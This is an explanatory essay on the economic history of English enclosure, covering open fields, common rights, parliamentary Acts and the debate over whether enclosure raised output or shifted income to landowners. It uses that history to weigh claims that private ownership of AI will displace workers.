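# What the economic history of enclosure predicts about AI and labor displacement

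## English enclosure and why AI is compared with it

Enclosure replaced scattered strips of farmland and shared use rights with compact private holdings whose owners could exclude everyone else. In England it began as early as the 12th century and was largely complete by the end of the 19th. Its best-known phase ran from about 1750 to 1830, when Parliament passed thousands of private Acts, each reorganizing the land of a parish, a local district that usually coincided with a village. Historians still disagree about whether enclosure raised farm output, whether it made rural people poorer, and whether it created a class that had only wages to live on.

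Some writers now call the private ownership of AI a new enclosure. The comparison usually implies that workers will fare badly, and how credible that prediction is depends partly on what English enclosure took and from whom.

### The village before enclosure

Across much of lowland England, and most typically in the Midlands, villagers grew their grain in large, unfenced open fields divided into long, narrow strips. A village often had three such fields, and each household's strips were scattered across all of them. Slater (1907), in *The English Peasantry and the Enclosure of Common Fields*, estimated that a twenty-acre holding would consist of about thirty strips of half an acre to an acre each. He also reported that at Castor in Northamptonshire, which kept its open fields into the 1890s, a farmer might hold 175 acres in 192 parcels.

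Each strip was already private property, and only its owner or the owner's tenant could plow and sow it. But neighbors shared the grazing. After harvest, people with common rights (rights to use land they did not own) grazed their animals on the stubble of the whole field, and also on the field left fallow that year. Everyone had to follow the same timetable, because one farmer's late crop would keep the whole village's animals off the field. At Laxton in Nottinghamshire, Slater found an elected "field jury" that settled disputes. Castor's farmers met every spring to choose a crop for the fallow field. By village tradition, if they failed to agree, anyone with grazing rights could use the field as pasture, even if a neighbor had planted crops there. Slater found no case of this happening.

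*Who had access to common land?* (Shaw-Taylor, 2025) describes two other kinds of land that carried common rights. In the common meadow, individuals owned plots of hay, and shared grazing began once they had carried the hay off. The "waste" was permanent rough pasture, such as heath, fen or moor. The lord of the manor owned the soil, but villagers with rights grazed animals there and sometimes cut turf or gorse for fuel.

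Estimates of how much land was common differ widely. Shaw-Taylor suggests perhaps half of England and Wales in 1500. *Common Rights to Land in England, 1475–1839* (Clark and Clark, 2001) uses a sample of land owned by charities to estimate that 27 percent was common in 1600 and, tentatively, about a third in 1500. It estimates that waste the landless could use made up only 4 percent of land, and most of that waste was poor.

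That last figure conflicts with a popular belief, repeated in the University of Oxford's *Enclosing the English Commons*, that anybody could graze cattle or grow food on common land. Common rights came with land in the open fields or with particular cottages. Manor courts also set limits, called stints, on how many animals each holder could graze. A cottage right typically covered two cows and six to ten sheep, while a farmer might be allowed one cow for every thirty acres.

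People in an 18th-century village depended on land and wages to very different degrees. Landowners, from the lord of the manor down to families with a few acres, owned the strips. Tenant farmers rented land from them and hired laborors to work it. Cottagers had a cottage and little or no farmland, and lived partly on wages and sometimes on common rights. Landless laborers lived almost entirely on wages. To find out which groups held common rights, Shaw-Taylor traced the owners and tenants of the cottages that carried them in several villages of the south-east Midlands. At Weston Turville in Buckinghamshire in 1798, laborers made up 64 percent of adult men but at most 18 percent of the tenants of the 53 dwellings with common rights. Farmers held 69 percent of those tenancies, and a single farmer might hold as many as five. Shaw-Taylor concludes that by the end of the century 85 percent of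 agricultural laborers had no access to common land.

That finding matters a great deal for any claim about what the poor lost, but it covers one region at a late date and counts only people with a recognized right. It leaves out, for example, a laborer's wife who gathered fuel on the waste because nobody stopped her.

### Piecemeal, by agreement and by Act

Owners enclosed land in several ways, often using more than one in the same parish. In piecemeal enclosure, a farmer bought or swapped neighboring strips until they formed a block, then fenced it. Enclosure by agreement redivided a whole parish at once, but every landowner had to consent, so it was practical mainly where there were few landowners. Slater also describes cases where one buyer acquired all the conflicting rights, and others that rested on force or fraud. Parliamentary enclosure, by private Act, could override owners who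 objected.

Enclosure by the older methods continued after the Acts began. Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2024), in *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures*, cite local research on four southern counties in which agreements outside Parliament were as common as Acts in the 18th and early 19th centuries. They also describe Elmstone Hardwicke in Gloucestershire, which had no Act by 1838 but had one farm that was 72 percent enclosed. The rest of that farm's land was still in the open fields or in claims on the commons. A parish without an Act could therefore still be enclosed, which complicates every statistical comparison between parishes with and without Acts.

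The Tudor and Parliamentary waves of enclosure also differed. In the late 15th and 16th centuries, Tudor landlords turned cropland into sheep pasture to profit from wool, and some evicted the villagers who had farmed it. The Crown worried about empty villages and idle men, and Parliament passed several laws against the practice, with little effect. By the Parliamentary wave, the state supported enclosure, and Parliament supplied the legal means for it. The most vivid stories of sheep replacing people come from the Tudor wave, while most of the modern statistical work on yields concerns the Parliamentary one, so evidence from one wave doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

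Heldring and colleagues count 5,383 enclosure Acts, and the UK Parliament's *Key dates* gives 5,265 between 1604 and 1914, a difference too small to matter here. Of Parliament's total, 3,828 fell between 1750 and 1819. UK Parliament's *Enclosing the land* gives the enclosed area as about 6.8 million acres, just over a fifth of England. According to Slater, about two-thirds of the Acts dealt with open fields and the rest only with waste.

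### How an Act worked

Landowners who wanted to enclose land in a parish started by hiring a lawyer to draft a bill, holding a public meeting, and posting their petition on the church door on three summer Sundays. They then sent the bill to Parliament with a document listing every landowner, the value of each holding, and whether its owner consented, dissented or was neutral.

Parliament measured this consent by the value of the land each owner held, not by the number of owners. The usual threshold was three-quarters or four-fifths by value. If the land of a parish was worth £1,000 a year, three large owners holding £760 of it could meet the three-quarters threshold even if forty small owners holding the other £240 objected. Laborers and cottagers who owned no land were not counted. Heldring and colleagues found that no official figure existed until a general Act of 1836 set two-thirds, and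 some parishes got their Acts with less than three-quarters in favor. A summary of the research published by the Hoover Institution, an American policy institute, nevertheless presents three-quarters as a fixed requirement.

A committee of members of Parliament, typically from the same part of the country, then checked the bill against the standing orders, a long list of legal requirements. Not meeting these in detail was a leading reason bills failed. If the committee was satisfied, the House voted, and it normally followed the committee's recommendation.

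Power then passed to the commissioners, usually three men whom the promoters had already named in the bill. A surveyor mapped the land, and the commissioners held meetings at which villagers claimed their rights. This could take a long time, because many rights to the commons were informal and rested on memory. Someone who held title to ten strips could prove it easily, but it was harder for someone whose family had always cut turf on the marsh. Claimants could appeal to the local magistrates or to the Court of Chancery in London if they could afford to.

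Finally the commissioners issued their award, a legal document with a map that assigned each owner a compact block and extinguished the common rights. They posted it on the church door and had it read out in public. At Kingston Deverill in Wiltshire, the commissioners first met in June 1782 and issued the award in August 1785. The new owners then had to fence or hedge their land, and they shared the costs in proportion to their holdings. These expenses were hardest on people with little cash.

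Barton-upon-Humber, in north Lincolnshire, is an example of an enclosed parish. According to the Lincolnshire Extensive Urban Survey's *Barton-upon-Humber* (2022), the parish had three open fields of 1,490, 1,190 and 1,890 acres, along with riverside meadows, a marsh, pastures for cows and horses, and common grazing on the high ground to the south. Three commissioners and two surveyors laid out new roads, drains and embankments, and divided the land between 1793 and 1796, though Heldring and colleagues date the start to 1797. Afterwards three owners held almost 63 percent of the land. Another 123 people shared the rest, and 116 of them had less than 100 acres each.

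The 63 percent describes ownership in Barton only after the award, and the large owners who pushed for enclosure presumably already held much of the parish. Part of any increase was also compensation for the tithe, a right to a tenth of the parish's farm output. George and Sarah Uppleby, who owned one of the three holdings, received land in exchange for giving up the tithe. Barton was also unusual because few of its owners had enclosed any land before the Act, whereas most parishes had already been partly enclosed piecemeal.

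### What the economic terms mean

An invented parish helps explain the terms used in the argument about enclosure. Before enclosure, it produces £1,000 worth of food a year. Laborers receive £500 of this in wages, landowners receive £300 for the use of their land, and tenant farmers keep £200. After enclosure, the same land produces £1,200 worth, of which laborers receive £480, landowners £500, and farmers £220.

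Productivity, or output relative to inputs, has risen, with yield (output per acre) up 20 percent. Total factor productivity compares output with all the inputs combined, so it would have risen by less than that if the farmers had also spent more on seed, manure or equipment. The labor share, the fraction of total income that goes to workers, has fallen from 50 percent to 40, so the laborers as a group are slightly poorer even though the parish is richer.

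The landowners' £500 is rent, the income an owner receives because an asset is scarce and others can be kept from it. Rent can rise because land has become more productive, or because a landlord manages to charge the tenant more even if output hasn't changed. Historians who find higher rents after enclosure therefore still have to show where the money came from, which is a large part of their dispute over output.

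An outside option is what a worker can live on if they refuse a job. A cottager with two cows on the common could turn down a very low wage, at least for a while, so a farmer had to offer more than the cows provided. If the cottager lost the cows, the lowest wage they would accept fell. When many households lose their other means of living and come to depend on wages, historians call the process proletarianization. Slater described a villager who ended up "entirely dependent on a weekly wage."

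The wage also depends on labor demand, or how much work employers want to hire at each wage. A family could lose its cow and still end up better off if the new farms, or a cotton mill forty miles away, needed enough workers, and even a family that kept its cow could suffer if the farms needed fewer.

### Three comparisons under one word

People have applied the word "enclosure" to things other than land for some time. *A Short History of Enclosure in Britain* (Fairlie, 2009), for example, extends it to intellectual property. But McDonagh and Griffin, who study protests over land, are wary of histories that rely heavily on a single story of "the closing of the commons." Applying the word to AI raises a further difficulty, because it then covers three separate claims.

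One claim compares shared knowledge to common land. AI firms train models on text, pictures and code that people made available for others to use, then charge for access to those models. In England, many people used the waste or the stubble field until one owner gained the right to keep them out. The comparison is loose because land is rival, since grass that one flock eats is gone for the next. Knowledge is non-rival, so one person's use leaves no less for others, and a web page is still there after a firm has trained a model on it. If AI firms have fenced anything off, it must be the model, or perhaps the income that writers and artists used to earn from their work.

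Another claim is that a few owners control what everyone else needs in order to produce. In AI, they control the most capable models and the compute (chips and data centers) that trains and runs them. They are compared with landlords, whose tenants could not farm without rented land. This claim would hold even if every AI company had paid for every page it used. It is more about ownership in general than about enclosure, because English landowners charged rent on private strips long before any enclosure Act.

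Another claim is that AI will do the work people now live on and leave them without a comparable living. This has two counterparts in the history of enclosure. The cottager who lost the cow lost an outside option, while the laborer whose new employer needed fewer workers suffered from a fall in labor demand. Most employees today have no such outside option to lose, so they are closer to the laborers of Weston Turville than to the cottagers.

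Each claim can be true while the others are false. An open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, might put translators out of work while its maker collects no rent. A closed model might earn its owner a fortune and make the people who use it more valuable to their employers. Evidence for one claim is therefore not evidence for the other two, and a writer who moves from "they took our data" to "they will take our jobs" needs separate evidence for the job losses.

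The English evidence has to show whether enclosure raised output beyond what it would otherwise have been, and how much of any gain went to rent. It also has to show how many households had a viable outside option, and whether the people who left the land found better work within their own lifetimes or only their grandchildren did. For AI, the first question is whether the owners of models and compute can exclude others well enough to charge rent, when rivals can build substitutes and some give theirs away. The others are whether AI reduces overall labor demand or mostly shifts it between jobs, and whether the people who stand to lose will have any more say than cottagers had over enclosure bills.

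## The case that enclosure raised farm output

Supporters of enclosure thought open fields kept good farmers from farming well. In an 1808 report to the Board of Agriculture, which promoted better farming, the writer Arthur Young described the open-field farmer as "in chains." Whatever his soil, he had to grow what the village grew and "jog on with the rest," like one horse in a team.

Crop rotation was the clearest example. In most open-field villages, a third or a half of the cropland lay fallow each year so that the soil could recover. Improvers preferred a four-course rotation of wheat, turnips, barley and clover, which left no land fallow. Clover put nitrogen back into the soil, and turnips fed animals whose manure enriched it. But the village grazed its animals on the fallow field, so a farmer who sowed turnips on his strips there would be feeding his neighbors' sheep unless everyone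 agreed to change the timetable.

Scattered strips also wasted time and land. Farmers had to move tools and animals from one strip to the next, and they left unplowed paths, called balks, between strips. Because herds mixed on the common pasture, selective breeding was very difficult. Farmers also had less reason to invest, since a farmer who manured a strip shared some of the benefit with the owner of every animal that grazed there after harvest. In their bill of 1782, the landowners of Kingston Deverill called their scattered lands "incapable of any considerable Improvement" as they stood.

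Piecemeal enclosure didn't always solve these problems. William Marshall, who surveyed English farming district by district in the 1780s, found that owners in Yorkshire's Vale of Pickering had enclosed their land but still held it in pieces all over the township. An Act could consolidate the whole parish at once and give owners a secure title. McCloskey (1972) pointed out in *The Enclosure of Open Fields* that without an Act, a villager could accept enclosure and later claim his old grazing rights over his neighbors' land.

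The open fields had some advantages. Lazuka, Bengtsson and Svensson (2023), in *The Causal Effects of Enclosures on Production and Productivity*, mention economies of scale in grazing and accept that villages could adopt new rotations under collective rules. Castor's farmers did something similar at their spring meetings. The historian Joan Thirsk judged the whole system innovative and flexible. So the case for enclosure depends on how much better the enclosed farms did, which is hard to measure.

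### Comparing neighbors

Young's most striking evidence came from two parishes separated by a hedge, Childersley, which was enclosed, and Hardwicke, which still had open fields. Young thought the soil "perfectly similar," yet wheat yields were 50 percent higher in Childersley. Heldring and colleagues, who call this Young's natural experiment, also cite a survey of Barton-upon-Humber in which yields doubled after the Act.

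Young's comparison controls for soil but little else. Childersley's farmers may have had more money, more animals to manure the land, or larger farms, and Young, who campaigned for enclosure, had reason to publicize a pair of parishes that supported his argument. Barton's before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of enclosure from those of Britain's war with France, which began at the same time. Grain prices rose steeply during the war, which gave farmers everywhere a reason to spend more on their land.

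The historian Michael Turner compared many more villages. In work that Lazuka and colleagues cite, he found that in parts of England in 1801, villages enclosed in the previous fifty years produced 11 to 23 percent more crops than villages that would enclose in the next fifty. This is a fairer test than Young's because landowners in both groups eventually chose enclosure. It could still overstate the effect if the parishes with the most to gain enclosed first, or understate it because some of the later ones had probably enclosed part of their land already. Elsewhere Turner put the rise in yields at about 25 percent.

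### What higher rents imply

Turner estimated that enclosure cost at least £12 an acre on average, or £240 for a twenty-acre farm, almost five times what such a farm earned in a year. Heldring and colleagues infer that the gains must have been large, since owners would not otherwise have paid. But owners were paying to get higher rents. When Sir William Burrell visited Barton in 1758, he noted that good cropland there rented for only four shillings an acre, and he blamed the lack of enclosures.

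McCloskey complained that historians had concentrated on whether enclosure was fair and neglected whether it was efficient. Her way of measuring efficiency was to work backward from rents. Suppose a farm sells £100 worth of produce a year. The tenant pays £30 of it in rent, and the other £70 covers wages, seed, horses and the tenant's own living. After enclosure the landlord doubles the rent to £60, and the tenant can still pay for everything else. If prices haven't changed, the farm must now be producing £130 worth of food from the same inputs, so its productivity has risen by 30 percent. In general:

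productivity gain = percentage rise in rent × land's share of income

In the example, the gain is 100 percent × 0.30 = 30 percent. McCloskey used the same figures in a 1989 paper, because most of her sources reported that rents had doubled and she put land's share at 30 percent. She thought the gain could be as low as 6.5 percent on other estimates, and her first estimate, in 1972, was 7 percent.

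The calculation holds only if wages and prices stay constant, if doubling all inputs would double output, and if each input earns what it adds to production. The first condition fails in wartime, because expensive grain raises rents with or without enclosure. Historians argue about the last condition. Landlords may have been charging less than their land was worth before enclosure, so Allen (1982) thought higher rents might only show that income had moved from farmers to landowners.

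The timing of enclosure is also a puzzle, because if it was so profitable, owners of common fields had been forgoing income for centuries. Clark (1998), in *Commons Sense*, put the apparent loss at 15 percent of potential income but concluded that it had never really existed. In his view, enclosure generally didn't pay before 1750. Relative prices then shifted a little in its favor, and owners responded quickly to a modest profit. If he is right, the gain from replacing the open fields was small and depended on prices, so Parliament was not correcting a great failure.

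### Using failed bills to measure the gain

The most ambitious attempt to settle the matter is a study by Heldring and colleagues. The National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organization, released it as a working paper in 2022. The latest version dates from May 2024, and the bureau still listed it as a working paper in August 2026.

The wheat yields come from surveys that officials made around 1836, when Parliament was converting tithes into money payments. The surveys cover 3,641 rural parishes, of which 1,163 had been through Parliamentary enclosure between 1750 and 1830. In a simple comparison that adjusts for soil and location, yields were only 3 percent higher in the parishes Parliament had enclosed.

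The authors think that figure is much too low, because many parishes without Acts had enclosed by other means and already had whatever benefits enclosure brings. To correct for this, they needed something that made an Act more likely in some parishes than in others but had no other connection with farming.

The study used differences in how strictly parliamentary committees examined enclosure bills. About a fifth of all bills failed, and in Oxfordshire and Nottinghamshire about a third did. The local MPs on each committee had wide discretion over how strictly to apply the standing orders. A parish in an area with lenient MPs therefore had a better chance of getting an Act than a similar parish elsewhere.

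No full record of committee members survives, so the authors estimated leniency from how often bills passed. For each parish, they calculated the share of enclosure bills that had passed in the 350 nearest parishes, excluding the parish itself. For Meldreth in Cambridgeshire, those 350 parishes extend into Bedfordshire and Hertfordshire. That seems about right, because the committee for Meldreth's December 1812 petition included both MPs for Cambridgeshire and one for Hertfordshire.

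A parish was 58 percentage points more likely to have an Act if every nearby bill passed than if every one failed. Its wheat yields were also 0.26 log points higher (for small changes, log points are close to percentages). If the pass rate affected yields only by producing more Acts, an Act raised yields by 0.26 divided by 0.58, or 0.45 log points. This is an instrumental variable estimate, with the pass rate as the instrument.

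Heldring and colleagues report the estimate of 0.45 log points as a 45 percent increase, but that approximation is poor for a change this large, and the exact figure is about 57 percent. The standard error is 0.19, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 8 to 128 percent. The standard error was 0.14 in their June 2022 slides, so the estimate has become less precise since then.

They also tested whether lenient areas were richer or better farmed to begin with. The pass rate had almost no relationship with a parish's population or tax payments in 1525, its suitability for wheat, or how many MPs, nobles and prosperous farmers it had around 1700. These tests can't detect differences that arose later. Landowners who were rich and well organized in 1780 might have run better farms and also hired better lawyers, who got more of their bills passed.

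### Land, rents and turnips

The same method shows a large increase in land inequality. The authors used the values of 8.3 million plots to calculate the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone holds land of equal value and 1 if one person holds it all. They estimate that an Act raised it by 0.22, from a mean of 0.74. That would put an average parish at 0.96, close to the maximum, which is hard to believe as a typical result even after allowing for places like Barton. The simple comparison gives a rise of 0.04. The measure counts tenants as owning nothing and leaves out laborers who neither owned nor rented land, so it shows only part of the inequality in a village.

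For rents, Heldring and colleagues used Clark's data on charity-owned plots, which he had compiled from official inquiries. Some plots appear more than once, which made it possible to compare how a plot's rent changed when its parish got an Act with how rents changed on plots that never went through one. Relative to these comparison plots, rents rose by about £0.25 an acre in the decade of enclosure, or 25 percent of an average rent of about £1. The difference was £0.28 in the following decade, but by the fourth decade it was £0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. Heldring and colleagues attribute the decline to owners eventually enclosing the comparison plots as well.

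This evidence has an important advantage over the wheat yields because it follows the same land over time and doesn't depend on MPs. It also gives a much smaller estimate. Under McCloskey's formula, multiplying a 25 percent rise in rent by a land share of 0.30 gives a productivity gain of 7.5 percent.

The study's evidence on farming practice fits the improvers' account fairly well. Parishes with Acts grew more turnips, were more likely to use a four-course rotation, had fewer bad roads, and registered slightly more agricultural patents. These differences are modest and come from simple comparisons. In the instrumental-variable estimates, the results for turnips, rotations and roads hold, but the one for patents could easily be due to chance. So there is better evidence that enclosure helped farmers adopt known methods than that it made them more inventive.

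The result for roads complicates the argument about property. The commissioners' new roads would have helped farmers get grain to market even if the village had kept its common rights. Heldring and colleagues acknowledge that they measure the whole reorganization of a parish and can't isolate the effect of private ownership.

### How large the gain probably was

The 57 percent figure applies to parishes that would have an Act if bills in their area usually passed but not if they usually failed, rather than to English parishes in general. Parishes that had little left to enclose, and would never have petitioned, carry little weight in it.

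Heldring and colleagues also estimate the average effect over all parishes. In their introduction, they describe it as 75 to 78 percent smaller than the headline results, which would make the average yield gain about 12 percent. In the appendix, they instead apply the same percentages to the part of the gap between the simple and instrumented estimates that comes from averaging over different parishes, which would make the gain about 14 percent. Both figures are close to the lower end of Turner's range, but the researchers had to extrapolate for the parishes least inclined to enclose.

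Even for the parishes it does describe, the headline figure is probably too high. One check replaced the yes-or-no measure of enclosure with the share of a parish's land that its Act enclosed, and the coefficient rose to 1.68. Taken literally, this means that enclosing an entire parish would multiply its wheat yield by more than five. Young, as enthusiastic about enclosure as anyone, claimed a gain of 50 percent. But the check can't rule out much, because its standard error of 0.81 is so large that the true effect could also be a gain of 10 percent.

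Parishes close together share soils, markets and farming habits, and the pass rate might reflect these similarities. As another check, the authors recalculated it without each parish's nearest neighbors. Leaving out the closest 10 gives 0.54, and the result holds until about 100 are left out, after which it falls to zero.

The link should weaken somewhat with distance, since more distant parishes are more likely to have had different MPs. But the average county constituency contained 387 parishes, so many of those between the 100th and the 350th nearest must have sent their bills to the same MPs. If lenient committees explain the higher yields, the pass rate among those parishes should still predict yields. The link instead falls to zero, which suggests that something more local may be involved, though it could also mean that the remaining parishes are too few and scattered to give a reliable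 pass rate.

The yield records often omit enclosed land. Many Acts abolished the tithe on the land they enclosed, and the surveyors of the 1830s often recorded nothing for that land. In some parishes with Acts, the recorded wheat yield may therefore come from fields the Act did not enclose. Leaving out parishes known to have abolished their tithes barely changes the estimate, which becomes 0.46, but this removes only 150 parishes.

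The results for other crops are weaker. With the instrument, the effect is 0.19 for barley and 0.15 for oats, each with a standard error larger than the effect. In the Midlands, where open fields were most typical, a simple comparison of 275 parishes in Heldring and colleagues' slides shows no difference in wheat yields. That comparison has the same problem with earlier enclosures as the national one, but the national one still shows a 3 percent gain.

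The authors prefer their yield result to the 7.5 percent that rents imply. They argue that McCloskey's method needs strong assumptions and leaves out the changes farmers made in response to enclosure, such as investing more. They have a point, because if a farmer harvests more wheat by buying more manure and hiring more men to dig drains, much of the extra income pays for these inputs and the landlord can't collect it as rent. But this also means that a rise in yield overstates the rise in productivity. Productivity matters more here because only output beyond the cost of the extra inputs leaves the parish richer. A rise in wheat yields of 10 to 25 percent, with a smaller gain in productivity, fits most of the English evidence, though the simple comparisons allow a smaller rise in yields and the headline estimate a much larger one.

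### Swedish farms before and after enclosure

Swedish records show what individual farms produced from year to year, which English records rarely do. Lazuka and colleagues studied Scania, the grain-growing province in the far south, where each parish's vicar collected a tithe of the actual harvest and recorded what every farm paid. They used 1,239 farms between 1781 and 1865, of which 438 were enclosed in that period and 801 never were.

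Sweden's villages also had scattered strips. A law of 1757 let any one landowner start the enclosure of a whole village, but it mostly left farmers with fewer strips. Laws of 1803 and 1827 led to compact farms. One study compared the change in each farm's output after enclosure with the change over the same years on farms that were still open. This removes the effect of fixed differences between farms, such as better soil, and of anything that affected all of them, such as a bad harvest or a war.

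Crop output was 39 percent higher ten years after enclosure than it would otherwise have been, and 82 percent higher after thirty. The average over all the years following enclosure was much lower, at 20 to 25 percent, partly because the average enclosed farm appears in the records for only about eleven years afterward. The thirty-year figure therefore depends on a small number of farms. The reported gain of 3.4 percent a year applies to the first decade; an increase of 82 percent over thirty years works out at 2 percent a year.

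Like the English estimate, these percentages are slightly too low because the paper reads them directly off a roughly logarithmic scale. An average of 25 percent should be about 28 percent.

Part of the increase came from using more land. In the parish of Hög, cropland grew from a little over two-thirds of the land in 1804 to 90 percent two decades later, as farmers plowed up their meadows. Lazuka and colleagues argue that this wasn't the main cause, because output also rose by 20 to 25 percent relative to farm size. But they measured size in *mantal*, an old tax unit that didn't grow when a farmer plowed a meadow, so this figure probably includes some of the new cropland. Better evidence is that crop output rose about as much for farmers who stayed where they were as for those who had to move out to rougher land. Farms that took up new crops also gained more, roughly 25 percent compared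 with 15 percent for those that never did.

Farmers chose when to apply for enclosure, and they may have done so when they were ready to invest anyway. In the authors' preferred estimates, output on the farms that later enclosed was not growing faster than on other farms beforehand. Among the early enclosures, however, output had started to rise before the official date. The authors think farmers were preparing for enclosure by digging ditches and plowing meadows. The results are similar when they count from the first enclosure in each village instead.

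The Swedish study shows that enclosure could raise output considerably without moving much wealth between groups. Villagers shared the costs, and each farmer exchanged scattered land for compact land. The study also supports the claim that individual control rewards investment, at least where occupiers owned their farms. Those farms gained 20 to 25 percent. Crown land showed no measurable gain, and the estimate for manorial farms, which belonged to the nobility, was small and too imprecise to distinguish from zero. This difference matters for England, where tenants farmed much of the enclosed land. If a tenant drained a field, the landlord could charge more for it when the lease came up for renewal.

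## The case that enclosure mainly moved income to landowners

Landowners paid for enclosure because they expected higher rents, and they generally got them. Allen (1982), in *The Efficiency and Distributional Consequences of Eighteenth Century Enclosures*, called the reason for the increase "the great mystery." Enclosed farms may have produced more, so tenants could pay more. Or open-field tenants may have been paying less than the land was worth, and enclosure gave landlords a chance to raise rents to match. Nearly every Act canceled the existing leases in the parish, so tenants had to negotiate new ones.

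Suppose a farm sells £250 worth of produce a year. Wages, seed, horses and the living the farmer could earn elsewhere cost £130, so the most any tenant could pay in rent is £120. Under an old lease, this tenant pays £50 and keeps the other £70. An Act cancels the lease, and the landlord asks for £100. The tenant accepts because he is still £20 better off than he would be elsewhere. Rent has doubled, but the farm still produces £250 worth of food, and £50 a year has moved from the tenant to the landlord. Applying McCloskey's formula here would mean multiplying the 100 percent rise in rent by land's 20 percent share of income, which gives a 20 percent rise in productivity.

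### Young's 231 farms

To choose between the two explanations, Allen had to know both what land was worth and what tenants paid for it. He worked these out from Arthur Young's books about his tours of England in the late 1760s, which give the rent, crops, animals and workers of individual farms. Allen used 231 farms, most of them in the Midlands and the northeast, and classed 159 as enclosed, 27 as open and 45 as partly open.

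For each farm, he estimated the surplus, which is the value of what the farm produced minus the cost of everything except land. The costs included the farmer's own time, valued at a laborer's wage. If farmers compete for land, they should bid up the rent until it equals the surplus minus tithes and taxes.

| £ per acre per year | Surplus | Rent | Tithes and taxes | Left for the farmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
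| Open | 2.16 | 0.73 | 0.21 | 1.22 |
| Partly open | 1.62 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Enclosed | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

Rent took nearly all of the surplus on enclosed farms but only a third of it on open farms. Landlords could have raised open-farm rents to more than two and a half times their existing level before farmers were worse off than laborers. That fits the common 18th-century view that enclosure doubled or tripled rents. Even Young conceded in his 1808 report that, as a return on capital, the old system's profits "might, at the old rents, exceed the profits of the new."

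The farmers who stood to lose this money were prosperous. Open farms in the sample averaged 247 acres, so £1.22 an acre comes to about £300 a year on top of a laborer's wage. This transfer from tenants to their landlords is separate from whatever cottagers lost when they could no longer graze a cow.

The table also shows that enclosed farms had less than half the surplus per acre of open ones and paid slightly lower rents, which seems to conflict with the idea that enclosure raised rents. Allen thought common rights were the main reason. An open-field farmer sold wool from sheep that fed on the common, but the acres of the common didn't count as part of his farm.

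This also affected Allen's comparison of efficiency. He first treated every acre as equal and divided an index of each farm's output by an index of its inputs, adjusting for local prices. By this measure, open farms were 18 to 30 percent more efficient. He then valued each farm's land by its rainfall, warmth and common rights. Young hadn't recorded how many animals each farmer could graze, so Allen used the size of the farmer's flock as a substitute wherever the village had a common.

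By this method, the right to graze one sheep added about six shillings to the rental value of an acre. That is close to the yearly profit on a sheep kept on a common, which was 5.8 shillings by Young's own figures, and the match supports the estimate. The fact that grazing rights had value also counts against the "tragedy of the commons," the argument that people will overuse shared land until it is worth nothing to any of them.

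With land measured this way, enclosed farms were about 8 percent less efficient than open ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 23 percent less efficient to 6 percent more. The result is evidence against a large gain in efficiency, but it doesn't rule out a small one, and it depends heavily on a rough measure of common rights.

Crop yields followed a similar pattern. Wheat yielded 24.5 bushels an acre on open farms and 22.5 on enclosed ones, and enclosed farms also had lower yields of barley and oats. Farmers on enclosed land did use the new methods more, growing clover on 12 percent of their cropland, compared with 4 percent on open farms, and leaving less land fallow. But none of the farms were on the heaviest clay, and Allen left out the few that were entirely pasture, so the sample can't show how enclosure affected either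 kind of farm.

It is also hard to explain why landlords would have accepted a third of the rent their land could bring in. Allen conjectured that some tenants held long leases at old customary rents and that others bargained as a group. Tenants in an open-field village decided together what to plant, so a landlord who wanted them to adopt a better rotation may have had to let them keep some of the benefit. Low rents may have cost him less than an enclosure Act would. Young recorded nothing about leases, so Allen couldn't test either idea.

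### What open-field farmers achieved

In *Enclosure and the Yeoman*, Allen (1992) used records from the south Midlands to make a broader argument that small open-field farmers were responsible for much of the growth in productivity since the Middle Ages, and that enclosure enriched landowners "without benefiting consumers, workers, or farmers." Heldring and colleagues cite the book as reporting a rise of just 1.9 percent in wheat yields.

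Allen's case looks strongest for wheat. *Technological Change, Marxist Contradictions and Institutional Revolutions* (Allen 2016) gives the book's yields for around 1800 by type of land, but the enclosed villages did better when he included barley, oats and beans. The last column of the table compares how far yields had risen since the Middle Ages in open and enclosed villages.

| District | Enclosed villages' lead in wheat | Lead in all four crops | Open villages' progress as a share of enclosed villages' |
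|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy clay | 2.2% | 14.7% | 76% |
| Light soil | −1.5% | 5.6% | 89% |
| Pasture | 4.8% | 8.1% | 86% |

Yields had roughly doubled since the Middle Ages, and open-field farmers had made most of that progress without enclosing. Small farms shared in the progress, since yields did not depend on farm size. Output per worker was also similar in open and enclosed villages, except in some old enclosures, where it was 81 percent higher. Allen attributes that difference to naturally better grassland.

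He accepts that open fields got in the way of some improvements. Clay soils flooded in spring, but villages couldn't get every owner to agree to pay for underground drains, which had to cut across many people's strips. Much Midland land would also have earned more as pasture, but villagers who lived by growing grain could block the change. Removing these obstacles was a real gain from enclosure, though a landlord who turned cropland into pasture could collect more rent while the village employed fewer people.

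The table compares yields in about 1800, so it can't show that the progress came before the main wave of Acts. Allen based that claim on estimates of national output that he published in 1999. *Beyond Enclosure* (Wilson, 2025) reports that Allen found farm production doubled between 1520 and 1739 and then stagnated until 1800, while Parliamentary enclosure was spreading. He called the first period the yeoman's revolution, after the small farmers whose secure tenure encouraged them to invest, and the second the landlord's revolution.

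The historian Mark Overton puts the main rise in output after 1750, when it would coincide with the enclosure Acts. Allen objected that Overton had assumed each person always ate the same amount, so Overton's estimates of food production followed population. Even if Allen is right about the dates, a national total can't show what enclosure did, because output might have fallen after 1740 without it.

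Clark agrees that common fields wasted little, and his support is useful because he relied on different evidence. But his work doesn't support the claim that enclosure moved income to landowners. He inferred efficiency from rents, which works only if tenants were paying roughly what their land was worth. If they were, landlords could have taken little more from them, and enclosure before 1750 would have made little difference to either side.

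### Small owners and the Corbet tenants

Higher rents didn't hurt a villager who farmed his own land, because he kept any increase in its value. But he could still lose from enclosure because he had to help pay for it. The historian J. M. Neeson found that the number of small landowners fell by 21 percent in Northamptonshire parishes after enclosure and didn't change in parishes that stayed open. Heldring and colleagues, who cite her work, think many small owners couldn't borrow enough to cover their share of the costs and had to sell.

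Neeson followed both groups of parishes over time, so her comparison is more convincing than one made at a single date. But it only counts owners, so it can't show whether those who sold got a fair price. Some may have sold willingly because an enclosed farm fetched a higher price.

Landlords could also raise rents steeply without any enclosure. Wilson's undergraduate dissertation at the London School of Economics examines the estates of Sir Corbet Corbet in north Shropshire, a county where most land had been enclosed by the 16th century. Corbet gained control of the estates in 1783 and was soon in debt. An archdeacon who visited in 1799 reported that Corbet's tenants disliked him for his "rapacity."

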